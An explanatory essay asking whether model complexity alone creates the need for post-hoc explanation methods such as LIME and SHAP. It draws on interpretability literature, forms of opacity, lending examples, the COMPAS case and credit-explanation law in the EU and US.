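# Does model complexity by itself create the need for explanation methods?

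## The claim, the argument behind it and its terms

Machine learning systems make predictions with models fitted to data, and explainable machine learning is the field that tries to help people understand those predictions. Researchers in the field have built many tools for this, and many of their papers justify the tools by arguing that the most accurate models are too complex for anyone to understand by looking at them, so people need something separate to explain them. Lundberg and Lee (2017) state this claim plainly in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They write that a simple model is its own best explanation, because it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. Because a complex model is not easy to understand, they argue, "we must use a simpler explanation model", which they define as any interpretable approximation of the original. Their examples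 of complex models are deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of small calculations, and ensembles, which combine the outputs of many smaller models.

This is a standard motivation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) wrote that where a model meets none of the criteria for transparency, "a separate method must be devised". One of their tables lists whether each of eleven classes of model needs this separate analysis. Linear regression, decision trees and four other classes are marked "Not needed", while ensembles of trees, support vector machines and three kinds of neural network are marked "Needed". The table assigns these labels by class of model alone, with no column for who wants the explanation or why, although the survey elsewhere defines explainability relative to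 an audience.

In *Explainability in Machine Learning*, Bueff, Papantonis and colleagues (2022) describe a university course based partly on that survey. The course teaches the same division, in which opaque models require separate explanation methods. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) still give this motivation in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, where they tell clinical researchers that the field arose to deal with "black-box" models such as deep learning systems with millions of parameters.

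### The terms

A *model* here means the function that training produces. It takes an input, such as a patient's test results, and returns a prediction, such as a probability of heart disease. The training procedure that set the function's parameters (the numbers inside it) is separate from the model, and can also be hard to understand. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) follow the researcher Anders Søgaard in distinguishing between being unable to say how the training data led to these parameters and being unable to say why the model returns this output for this input. The claim about complexity concerns the second inability.

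A model's *complexity* is how many parameters it has, how many steps it takes and how many of its inputs interact, regardless of whether anyone can follow it. *Opacity* is a person's inability to know or understand what they need to about how a model works, so a model may be opaque to a patient but not to the engineer who built it. Papers often use the two words interchangeably, which makes the inference from "complex" to "nobody can understand it" look more direct than it is.

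A *black box* is a model whose workings are unavailable to a person. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user. The cause may be complexity or *secrecy*, which means withholding a model's code, parameters or data from people who might otherwise examine it. Rudin's definition in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) includes both causes.

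An *interpretable model* is one built so that its intended users can understand it by inspecting it. In Rudin's account, the builder usually achieves this by constraining the model's form, for instance by allowing it only a few variables. Guidotti and colleagues found that the literature recognised a small set of such models, namely decision trees, rules and linear models. A decision tree is a branching series of tests ("is the patient over 60?") that ends in a prediction, and a reader can trace the path that any given case takes. The strictest version of the idea is *simulatability*, which requires that a person can work through the model by hand, from input to prediction, in reasonable time. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a looser standard. They count a linear regression as interpretable because a reader can take each weight as the effect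 of one feature on the prediction, even without grasping the whole model at once. They add that this stops working at some point before the number of features reaches the hundreds.

A *post-hoc explanation method* produces an account of a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. The account is separate from the model and may match it well or badly. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation agrees with what the model does. Guidotti and colleagues note that when the explanation is itself a small model, researchers measure fidelity much as they would measure accuracy, but they compare the small model's outputs with the black box's outputs instead of the truth.

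### How LIME and SHAP work

*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) calls LIME and SHAP the two most widely adopted post-hoc methods, and the dispute over complexity is largely about tools of this kind.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. It first describes the input in units a person recognises, which for a text are the words present in it, whatever encoding the original model uses. It then makes many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random, runs the original model on each copy and records the predictions. The closer a copy is to the original text, the more weight it gets. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the weighted results, using a limited number of words, and the coefficients of this linear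 model are the explanation. Formally, LIME selects from a class $G$ of simple models the $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $f$ is the original model, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the input $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the weighted copies, and $\Omega$ measures how complex $g$ is. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Such a list has to match the model only for inputs close to that patient, a standard the paper calls local fidelity.

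SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the gap between a model's prediction for one case and its base value, and divides that gap among the input features. The base value is the prediction one would expect before knowing anything about the case. The arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for sharing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players and the gap as the payout. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk of a disease is 10%, the model puts one patient's risk at 15%, and SHAP assigns +2 percentage points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication. These values describe how the model uses the features, not necessarily what causes the disease.

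The difficulty is that a feature's contribution can depend on what one knows already. Take an invented model that estimates the risk of flu from fever and cough. Its base value is 10%. The expected prediction is 30% for someone known only to have a fever, 20% for someone known only to have a cough, and 60% for someone with both. Fever adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after cough. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so fever gets 30 points and cough, by the same reasoning, gets 20. Together they make up the 50 points between 10% and 60%. For any number of features the formula is

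$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $f_x(S)$ is the prediction expected when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is learned after the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The sum runs over every such $S$.

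Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one contribution per feature, only these values meet three conditions. The contributions and the base value must sum to the model's prediction. A feature missing from the input must get a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, that feature's contribution must not fall. Calculating the values exactly can take a lot of computation, since twenty features form more than a million groups, so for many models the software estimates them from a sample of groups.

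### The argument in four premises

Lundberg and Lee's statement goes straight from "not easy to understand" to "must use". Other parts of their paper supply some of the steps in between, and with all the steps written out the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can understand a sufficiently complex model by inspecting it, even with full access.
2. Someone has a purpose that requires understanding the model.
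3. No model that people can understand by inspection would do the job well enough.
4. A post-hoc explanation method supplies the understanding that the purpose requires.

Therefore, that person needs a post-hoc explanation method.

The words "even with full access" in premise 1 exclude cases where a model is hard to understand only because its workings are secret. Someone with an open-weight model has full access, since anyone can download and inspect its trained parameters. Hatherley and colleagues apply the premise to medicine, arguing that examining a diagnostic system would not help a doctor understand its reasoning because such systems often contain millions of parameters tied to particular features of an image or a text, more than human short-term memory can hold.

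The argument needs premise 2 because people don't always need to understand a model. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a program that detects whether a picture contains a cat. They say we can accept any black box if no important decision depends on the answer. Lundberg and Lee's introduction does name purposes for understanding a model, including appropriate trust and finding out how to improve it. Ribeiro and colleagues give a concrete example. They trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts that were not in its training data. LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer deciding whether to release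 the classifier would want to know this and could not have learned it from the accuracy figure.

Someone with such a purpose might still avoid the problem by using a different model, but premise 3 rules this out. Its defenders rely on examples where switching models looks hopeless. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) take the task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. They argue that the vocabulary alone is too large for a short set of rules or a small tree to be accurate enough, and that words also interact, as in "This is not bad", where two words that are negative separately make a positive sentence. They grant that in some applications interpretable models are as accurate as others, and that people then prefer them for their transparency.

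Premise 4 concerns explanation methods, and it has to fit premise 2. A method must provide the kind of understanding that the purpose requires. A doctor deciding whether to override a single prediction and a developer deciding whether to release a classifier want to understand different things, so a method might help only one of them.

Whether the premises support the conclusion also depends on how broadly "post-hoc explanation method" is read. Under the definition above, the term covers almost any procedure for studying a trained model. This makes the conclusion easier to reach, because if inspection fails and replacing the model is ruled out, such a procedure is nearly all that remains. If the term means only LIME, SHAP and similar methods, the four premises don't establish the conclusion, because premise 4 doesn't exclude other ways of getting the same understanding.

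### What "by itself" adds

If complexity *by itself* creates the need for explanation methods, then premise 1 is sufficient, and the need exists for any model past some level of complexity, regardless of what the model is for or what simpler models are available. The table of "Needed" and "Not needed" in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey reads naturally as this strong claim. A weaker claim is that complexity creates the need only in combination with other conditions. Lundberg and Lee's paper as a whole is closer to the weaker claim, because they limit the importance of understanding to "many applications" and say that complex models are "often" the most accurate. They leave out these qualifications in the two sentences that introduce the explanation model.

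Part of the strong claim's appeal comes from conflating the conclusion that a person doesn't understand a model with the conclusion that they need a particular kind of tool. Premise 1 supports the first conclusion fairly directly, at least for someone who can only inspect the model, but the second also needs the other premises. Some people accept the first without the second. Rudin agrees that deep networks tend to be too complicated for any human to comprehend, but for high-stakes decisions she recommends building an interpretable model in the first place. Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc methods, yet they too observe that some of the ethical problems with black boxes in medicine can be solved without explaining how the model works. For example, information about a system's reliability can help a clinician justify accepting or overriding its output. She might know how often it errs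 on patients like hers and act on that without knowing how it reached its result.

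## Opacity from secrecy and opacity from complexity

Premise 1 is about people who have full access to a model and still can't understand it. Many people affected by a model never get that access, so it matters how much of their difficulty would remain if they did. Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the machine 'thinks'*, and many later writers use this distinction to answer that question.

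One form of opacity is intentional secrecy by companies or states. According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), developers let only people inside the organisation see components such as the training data, the training algorithm or the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). Another form is technical illiteracy. Reading code is a specialist skill, so most people couldn't follow a system's code even if its owner shared it. The last form comes from machine learning itself, at the scale where it is useful. Burrell attributes it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". In one of her examples, a neural network recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a horizontal bar or a closed loop, but the network's weights don't divide the task into such steps.

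Only this last form affects experts who have access to the whole model. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many nodes, connections and weights for anyone to examine them all. Premise 1 is about this situation.

Rudin defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, proprietary, or both. This definition excludes non-proprietary models that are opaque only to people without technical training, but it includes very simple models that a company keeps secret. So when a paper argues that people need explanation methods because they face black boxes, the problem it describes may be secrecy rather than complexity.

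*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, from "standard" opacity, which comes from how a system processes data. It adds "deep" opacity, which concerns the information that data contain and whether conclusions about it would hold under new methods or with more data. Publishing or simplifying a model wouldn't obviously reduce deep opacity, since the uncertainty is about the data.

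### A test based on disclosure

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits Burrell with the argument that the forms of opacity should be kept apart because they need different remedies. The obvious remedy for secrecy is disclosure, so one test is whether the opacity would disappear if the owner published the model's exact form and every parameter, and a competent reader studied them without any explanation tool.

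If a competent reader with full access to the model could find out what they needed to know, the opacity came from secrecy or a lack of training. These are easy to tell apart, because someone who already has the model but can't read it needs a course or an expert, not more disclosure. If the competent reader still couldn't find out what they needed to know, the cause lies in the model.

Take an invented lender that uses a scorecard with six coefficients. An applicant gets 1 point for each thousand of annual income, 4 for each year in her job and 2 for each year at her address. She loses 15 points for each missed payment, 5 for each open loan and half a point for each percentage point of her credit limit that she is using. The lender accepts anyone who scores 10 or more. Someone who earns 40,000, has been in her job for three years and at her address for four, has missed two payments, has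 two open loans and is using 40% of her limit scores

$$40 + 12 + 8 - 30 - 10 - 20 = 0$$

and the lender refuses her. With one missed payment instead of two she would have scored 15 and got the loan. Anyone who has the scorecard can work this out by hand.

Now suppose the lender uses an ensemble of 500 decision trees of depth 6. Each tree applies up to six yes-or-no tests to the applicant, such as whether she has missed more than one payment. A tree has up to $2^6 = 64$ leaves, so the ensemble has up to 32,000. Each leaf holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from the 500 leaves the applicant reaches. To score one applicant by hand, a reader has to work through up to 3,000 tests, which takes a little over four hours at five seconds each. The reader would get the right score but still couldn't say what produced it. Missed payments might come up in hundreds of the trees, each time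 in combination with different tests, so their overall effect on this applicant isn't written down anywhere. To find out whether one fewer missed payment would reverse the refusal, the reader would have to rework every tree that includes a test for them.

The lender can publish either model or withhold it, which gives four cases:

| | Withheld | Published |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorecard with six coefficients** | Outsiders can't see why the lender refused someone. Publishing the scorecard would remove the opacity for anyone who can multiply and add. | A competent reader can calculate any score and find the changes that would reverse a refusal. |
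| **Ensemble of 500 trees** | Outsiders can't see the reasons or examine the model. Publishing it would let experts test it, but they still couldn't read the reasons off it. | Experts can check which inputs it uses and run it on any applicant. They can't tell by reading it why someone scored badly. |

Disclosure can answer some questions even about the ensemble. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's model takes race or postcode as an input can check a list of the questions in the trees, and this works as reliably for 500 trees as for one. An applicant who wants to know why she was unsuccessful may still find the same published ensemble opaque. Whether a published model is opaque therefore depends on what the reader needs to know as well as on the model.

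While the lender withholds its model, outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies. If the lender says the model is too complex to explain, they can't check whether this is true.

*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) reports a parallel classification by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who distinguishes the "natural opacity" of some deep learning methods from opacity that courts and governments can deal with by using experts. He contrasts those methods with a decision tree, which he says might be complex but would still be transparent. On this view, opacity comes from the way a system reaches its decisions, and complexity alone isn't enough to cause it. That is plausible for one tree, because a reader can follow a single path through even a large tree and see the reasons for a decision. It doesn't carry over easily to the ensemble, whose score is a sum over 500 transparent trees, because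 a reader could read every tree and still not know what mattered in the total.

### COMPAS and the cost of guessing

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a proprietary model that predicts whether someone will be arrested after release. According to Rudin, it was widely used for parole and bail decisions in the United States when she wrote. Secrecy is the documented obstacle to understanding the model, and its complexity is unclear to outsiders. Rudin says the calculation uses more than 130 factors, but a simple sum can also have that many inputs, and she says only that the model "seems to be nonlinear".

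Publishing COMPAS would answer some important questions however complex it turned out to be. For example, the score doesn't depend on the seriousness of the current crime, and judges have to combine the two themselves. Rudin suspects many judges don't know this and points out that they could see it if the model were transparent. She also calculates that if people filling in the survey mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of surveys will contain at least one error. A defendant who had the model could correct the entries and recalculate the score.

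People without access to a model have tried to infer what it does. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS. Because this linear model depended on race, ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too, even after age and criminal history were taken into account. Rudin argues that the inference fails because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate the predictions of one that doesn't. If COMPAS depends on age in a nonlinear way, a linear model can't match it exactly using age alone, and the race term may account for part of the difference. Rudin argues only that ProPublica's model can't settle whether COMPAS uses race, and she hasn't shown that it doesn't. Someone with access to COMPAS could check whether race is an input.

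### Explaining a secret model from outside

ProPublica's linear model was a post-hoc explanation in the broad sense, and it was needed because the model it explained was secret. LIME can also explain a secret model, because it requires only the ability to submit altered inputs and see the model's predictions.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) treats building explanation capacities into decision systems as a remedy for technical illiteracy and for the differences between algorithms and human reasoning, but says that secrecy "can be hard to solve" and that people may not always want to solve it. Secrecy is hard to solve when the owner has to build in the explanations, because an owner who wants secrecy can refuse. But outsiders with query access can produce explanations without the owner's help.

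Explanation methods may approximate a secret model very well if the model is simple. Suppose the lender's website returns a score for any details entered. An outsider enters one set of details and then six variations, each changing one feature by one unit. If the model is linear, the six differences in score are its coefficients, and the outsider can check that it is linear by predicting the scores of a few more applicants. A linear fit of the kind LIME uses, if allowed all six features, would find the same coefficients and have perfect fidelity. Fitted to the ensemble, it would give an approximation that might be good near one applicant and poor elsewhere. In this example, the method works best on the secret scorecard, where the lender could have made it unnecessary by publishing the six coefficients.

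Companies have reason to worry that explanations will help others copy their models. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes the model extraction attack, in which someone sends a model many queries, records the predictions and trains a substitute that is nearly as accurate. Explanations make the attack easier because a faithful explanation reveals how the model treats a whole group of cases. Zhong and colleagues fear that companies will therefore avoid interpretable models, and they propose Faithful Defense, a method that lets a company explain its refusals while keeping an interpretable model secret.

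Faithful Defense works on decision sets, which are collections of rules. In lending, such a model refuses anyone who meets every condition in at least one rule. If one rule refuses everyone with an income below \$5,000, giving "income below \$5,000" as the explanation would reveal the entire rule. Faithful Defense adds other conditions that are true of the applicant, so the explanation might become "income below \$5,000 and age 20 or under". The model does refuse everyone who fits this description, but a competitor can't tell from it what happens to a 30-year-old with the same income. Formally, an explanation $e$ is faithful when it contains all the conditions $f_r$ of a rule that the applicant meets ($f_r \subseteq e$). The method looks for the faithful explanation within a length limit that describes the fewest people in the company's data. Zhong and colleagues compared it with other ways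 of giving explanations under three attacker strategies, and report that it protected the model effectively.

"Faithful" has a narrow meaning here. A 20-year-old who reads that explanation might expect to get the loan at 21, and would be wrong, because the rule has nothing to do with age. Zhong and colleagues justify the explanation by arguing that the lender could have split the rule in two, one for people aged 20 and under and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The explanation would then state a complete rule of the model. This is correct, but the applicant would still have a false idea of what she could change. The company withholds the decision set for commercial reasons. A person could read the whole set if it were released, so complexity plays no part in the need for Faithful Defense.

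### Access without understanding

Open-weight language models are the opposite case, because their parameters are public. Developers often keep the training data secret, but this mostly affects explanations of how the parameters got their values. Apart from any deliberate randomness in choosing words, the output for a given input depends only on the parameters and the code that applies them, so researchers have complete access to what determines it.

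That access helps a reader only a little. Someone who read one parameter per second would need almost 32 years to read a billion, and large language models have many billions. A language model's parameters also have no labels comparable to the questions about missed payments that a reader can find in the tree ensemble.

Developers have even more access to their models than the people who download them. Yet Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an April 2025 essay that developers don't understand how their own AI systems work either. He was arguing for more research into the internals of such models, so he had a reason to stress how much remained unknown. But Anthropic has full access to its own models, so secrecy can't explain the lack of understanding he describes.

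One could reply that the developers share a technical illiteracy with the rest of their field, and that people will learn to read these models as they once learned to read code. The disclosure test can't rule this out, because a "competent reader" can only be someone with the skills that exist at the time, so the test's result for a particular model could change. Open-weight models do show that disclosure alone isn't enough for current readers, which is premise 1.

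### How the law separates the two

European and American law on credit decisions treat a lender's wish for secrecy and the complexity of its model as separate problems. The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. She asked how the firm had reached this result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

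The court ruled that a company can't decide on its own that a trade secret outweighs the customer's right of access. The company must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The ruling also bars applying an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. A model can therefore stay secret from the customer while the authority or court examines it.

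Disclosing the algorithm wouldn't satisfy the duty to explain either. The court held that neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It added that the complexity of the operations doesn't relieve the company of its duty. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the process used. The court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them.

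The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. In the lending example, the lender would tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two. The lender can find this out by changing that entry and running the model again, which is as easy with the ensemble as with the scorecard and doesn't require understanding the ensemble as a whole. For the scorecard, publishing the six coefficients might or might not be enough, since the court referred to a *complex* formula. A customer who can't follow the arithmetic would still need someone to explain it, even though the model is simple.

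In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. The official comments on the regulation, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as *Comment for 1002.9*, say that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. A lender can therefore meet this standard without explaining how its model combines the factors. This is a lower standard than the one described by Zhong and colleagues, who take US credit law to require explanations that reveal the model's actual reasoning process.

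Complexity does make this duty harder to meet. According to the comments, one acceptable way to choose the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. A lender with the scorecard can do this by subtraction, because every factor has its own points. The ensemble doesn't assign points to factors, so its owner must first divide the score among them, for example with SHAP. The comments allow other methods that give substantially similar results, so they don't require SHAP, but even a lender with full access to the ensemble would need some procedure beyond reading it.

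The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) states that a lender can't excuse itself by saying that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", and that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give accurate reasons. A note adds that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate models, and that lenders who rely on them must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. On the bureau's reading, then, a lender whose explanation method isn't accurate enough has to change its model.

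The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but left the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The bureau has since amended the regulation, effective July 21, 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The core changes listed in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concern discrimination and special credit programmes, not the notice of reasons.

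Colorado has gone further on disclosure. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in the state must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This would help an applicant whose record wrongly shows a second missed payment. If the record is correct and the lender uses the ensemble, she will see every input but still not know which of them led to the denial.

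## What makes a model complex and hard to follow

The lender's ensemble of 500 trees stays hard to read after publication because it is complex. But "complex" can refer to several properties of a model, and a model can be complex in one way and simple in another. Premise 1, that nobody can understand a sufficiently complex model by inspecting it, may be true for only some kinds of complexity.

### Kinds of complexity

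The number of parameters is the most familiar measure of complexity, but it doesn't show how much computation a prediction takes. A decision tree in which every path is 20 tests long has over a million leaves, yet a reader gets a prediction after 20 tests. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, therefore suggests separating the size of a model from the computation behind one prediction. That computation can also differ between inputs to the same model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations a computer performs when it runs a model. In one of their decision trees, an input takes 17 operations if it reaches its leaf after five tests and 32 if it needs ten.

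Depth is the number of stages a model has to compute in order, each using the result of the one before. A linear model with 10,000 features has a single stage, because all 10,000 multiplications can be done at once and the results added up. In a neural network, the second layer can't start until the first is finished. Features *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of another, as with the words "not" and "bad". A linear model has no interactions, however many features it has.

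Another measure of a model's complexity is the length of its shortest complete description, which is roughly what computer scientists call its Kolmogorov complexity. If all 10,000 weights in the linear model equal 1, "add up all the features" describes it completely, but if the weights are unrelated numbers, any complete description will be about as long as the full list of weights.

A short description doesn't make a model easy to follow. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, discuss a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next. With a growth rate of 4 it is

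$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

Ten rounds of this formula can serve as a model that turns a starting value into a prediction. A start of 0.51 gives 0.530, and a start of 0.52 gives 0.996. Anyone with a calculator can get these results in a few minutes, so the model is simulatable. But most people couldn't tell from looking at the formula what a change of 0.01 in the input would do.

A model may also calculate intermediate values that have no familiar meaning. Slack and colleagues imagine a small network with two inputs, *a* and *b*. One of its intermediate values is −0.21*a* + 0.05*b* − 0.58, or zero if that is negative. Even if *a* were someone's age and *b* their income, nobody would have a word for that quantity.

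These four models rank differently on each measure:

| Model | Parameters | Calculations for one prediction | Stages in order | Interactions between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with 10,000 features | 10,001 | 20,000 | 1 | None |
| Decision tree with 20 tests on every path | Over 2 million | 20 | 20 | Up to 20 features at once |
| Small network with two inputs | 25 | About 40 | 3 | Both features |
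| Ten rounds of the population formula | 1 | 30 | 10 | None, as it has one input |

The small network also shows that some complexity comes from how a model is written. Its calculations use 25 parameters and look complicated, but with the weights pictured, and for any *b* between −200 and 200, it outputs "yes" when *a* is above a threshold and "no" otherwise. The threshold moves only between about −0.7 and −0.3 as *b* changes, so a decision tree with a single test on *a* would give almost the same predictions.

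### Lipton's three levels of transparency

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) expresses the common view that simple models such as linear regression are fairly easy for scientists to interpret but capture only fairly simple relations, and that neural networks solve harder problems but are more difficult to understand. Lipton challenged this view by asking what it would mean for a model to be transparent, and he distinguished three levels of transparency.

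A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole of it by hand in a reasonable time. Lipton accepts that people may disagree about what time is reasonable, but argues that human abilities are limited enough to keep their estimates within a few orders of magnitude of each other. By this standard, no class of model is interpretable just because of its form. Long lists of rules, deep trees and linear models with very many features may all be less transparent than a compact neural network.

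A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with obscure inputs fails this standard. If the lender replaced "missed payments" with an anonymous score bought from a data broker, the scorecard would still have only six coefficients, but nobody outside the broker would know what one of its inputs measured.

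Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, even with data they haven't seen, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

Lipton concludes that linear models have a clear advantage only in algorithmic transparency. They lose simulatability when they have too many features, and decomposability when their features are heavily engineered. A linear model often needs hand-made features to match the accuracy of a network, which can take raw inputs that people recognise. Lipton cites his own work on clinical data, where linear models came close to a network's accuracy only with such hand-made features.

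That argument gives networks a partial advantage at most. Decomposability covers parameters and calculations as well as inputs, and a network with recognisable inputs still has hidden units that nobody can name. A linear model with obscure inputs and a network with obscure hidden units both fail the standard. Lipton set out to show that linear models aren't always more transparent than deep networks, and he did, but he hasn't shown that the two are usually equally transparent.

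### Two hard cases

The small network with 25 parameters is far more simulatable than the linear model with 10,000 features. A person could work through the whole network in a few minutes, whereas the multiplications in the linear model would take almost 14 hours at five seconds each.

Although the linear model is much harder to work through than the network, it is much easier to learn about one feature at a time. In the linear model, the effect of raising a feature by one unit is a single weight, which is the same for every input. In the network, the effect depends on the starting point. Raising *a* from −85 to −84 changes nothing, while raising it from −1 to 0 turns a "no" into a "yes". Getting an overview of all 10,000 features in the linear model would still be hard, and would probably start with sorting the weights by size.

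The other hard case is a decision tree. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that a tree can learn a boundary as simple as *y* = *x* only by splitting it into many if-then rules. To count the rules, suppose *x* and *y* are whole numbers from 1 to 100 and the tree must answer "yes" exactly when *y* is greater than *x*. Each test compares *x* or *y* with a fixed number, so each leaf covers a rectangular block of pairs.

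The right answer is "no" for the 100 pairs in which *x* equals *y*. No two of these pairs can share a leaf. For example, a block that contains (20, 20) and (30, 30) also contains (20, 30), where the answer is "yes". These pairs therefore need 100 leaves. The 99 pairs in which *y* is one more than *x* need another 99, because a block that contains, say, (20, 21) and (30, 31) also contains (30, 21), where the answer is "no". The tree needs at least 199 leaves, and so at least 198 tests.

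A linear model expresses the same rule with two weights, +1 for *y* and −1 for *x*. A tree could express it with a single test if it were able to test the difference *y* − *x*. So how complex a model has to be depends on the building blocks its builder allows.

Each of the 198 tests is clear, so the tree is decomposable, yet someone could read all of them without noticing the rule. Sheh and Monteath say that tests like these are as informative to a human as the weights in a neural network. That comparison is too strong for two inputs, because a reader who coloured in the leaves on squared paper would see a staircase along the diagonal and could guess the rule. It is more plausible for 20 inputs, because the leaves can't be drawn this way.

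### Why simple models are interpretable

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, looks at models that people say they can understand and asks why, whereas other philosophers have mostly looked at models that people can't understand. He considers only the function itself, meaning what the model predicts for different inputs, and not how training produced the function or whether it matches the world. Wetzel and colleagues call this a functional interpretation, as opposed to a mechanistic one, which explains the operations inside the model.

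Räz finds that a linear model is interpretable because of the form of its equation. The features' contributions add up, so a reader can consider them one at a time. A given change in a feature also has the same effect whatever the input, so knowing how the model behaves near one input is enough to know how it behaves near all of them. For example, the lender's scorecard takes off 15 points for a missed payment, whoever the applicant is.

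Decision trees have neither property. A tree's predictions for applicants with high incomes may reveal nothing about its predictions for those with low incomes. A tree divides people into groups, and a reader can understand it through these groups because the tests that lead to each one also describe it ("income under 30,000 and more than one missed payment"). This works only for small trees. Without a limit on its size, a tree can grow until it fits any finite set of data perfectly, but its groups then follow no pattern that a reader could grasp. Räz notes that the only functions that belong to both families are constant ones, which give every input the same prediction.

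Additive models are interpretable for a similar reason to linear models. They keep the sum but replace each fixed weight with a curve. For example, the lender's points for income might rise steeply up to 30,000 and level off after 60,000. A reader can plot this curve and study it on its own, because the effect of income doesn't depend on the rest of the application. Räz also discusses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that builds a function from straight-line pieces and can multiply pieces from different features. Its user can rearrange the result into a part for each single feature, a part for each pair and so on, and can plot the parts that involve one or two features.

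From these cases Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to interpret: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single features, and more complicated interactions. These trade off against each other. Additive models allow almost any curve but no interactions, while MARS allows interactions but restricts the curves. A small tree can have interactions between many features and still be readable, because they are only a series of yes-or-no tests. Räz therefore doubts that one can give each model a single degree of interpretability.

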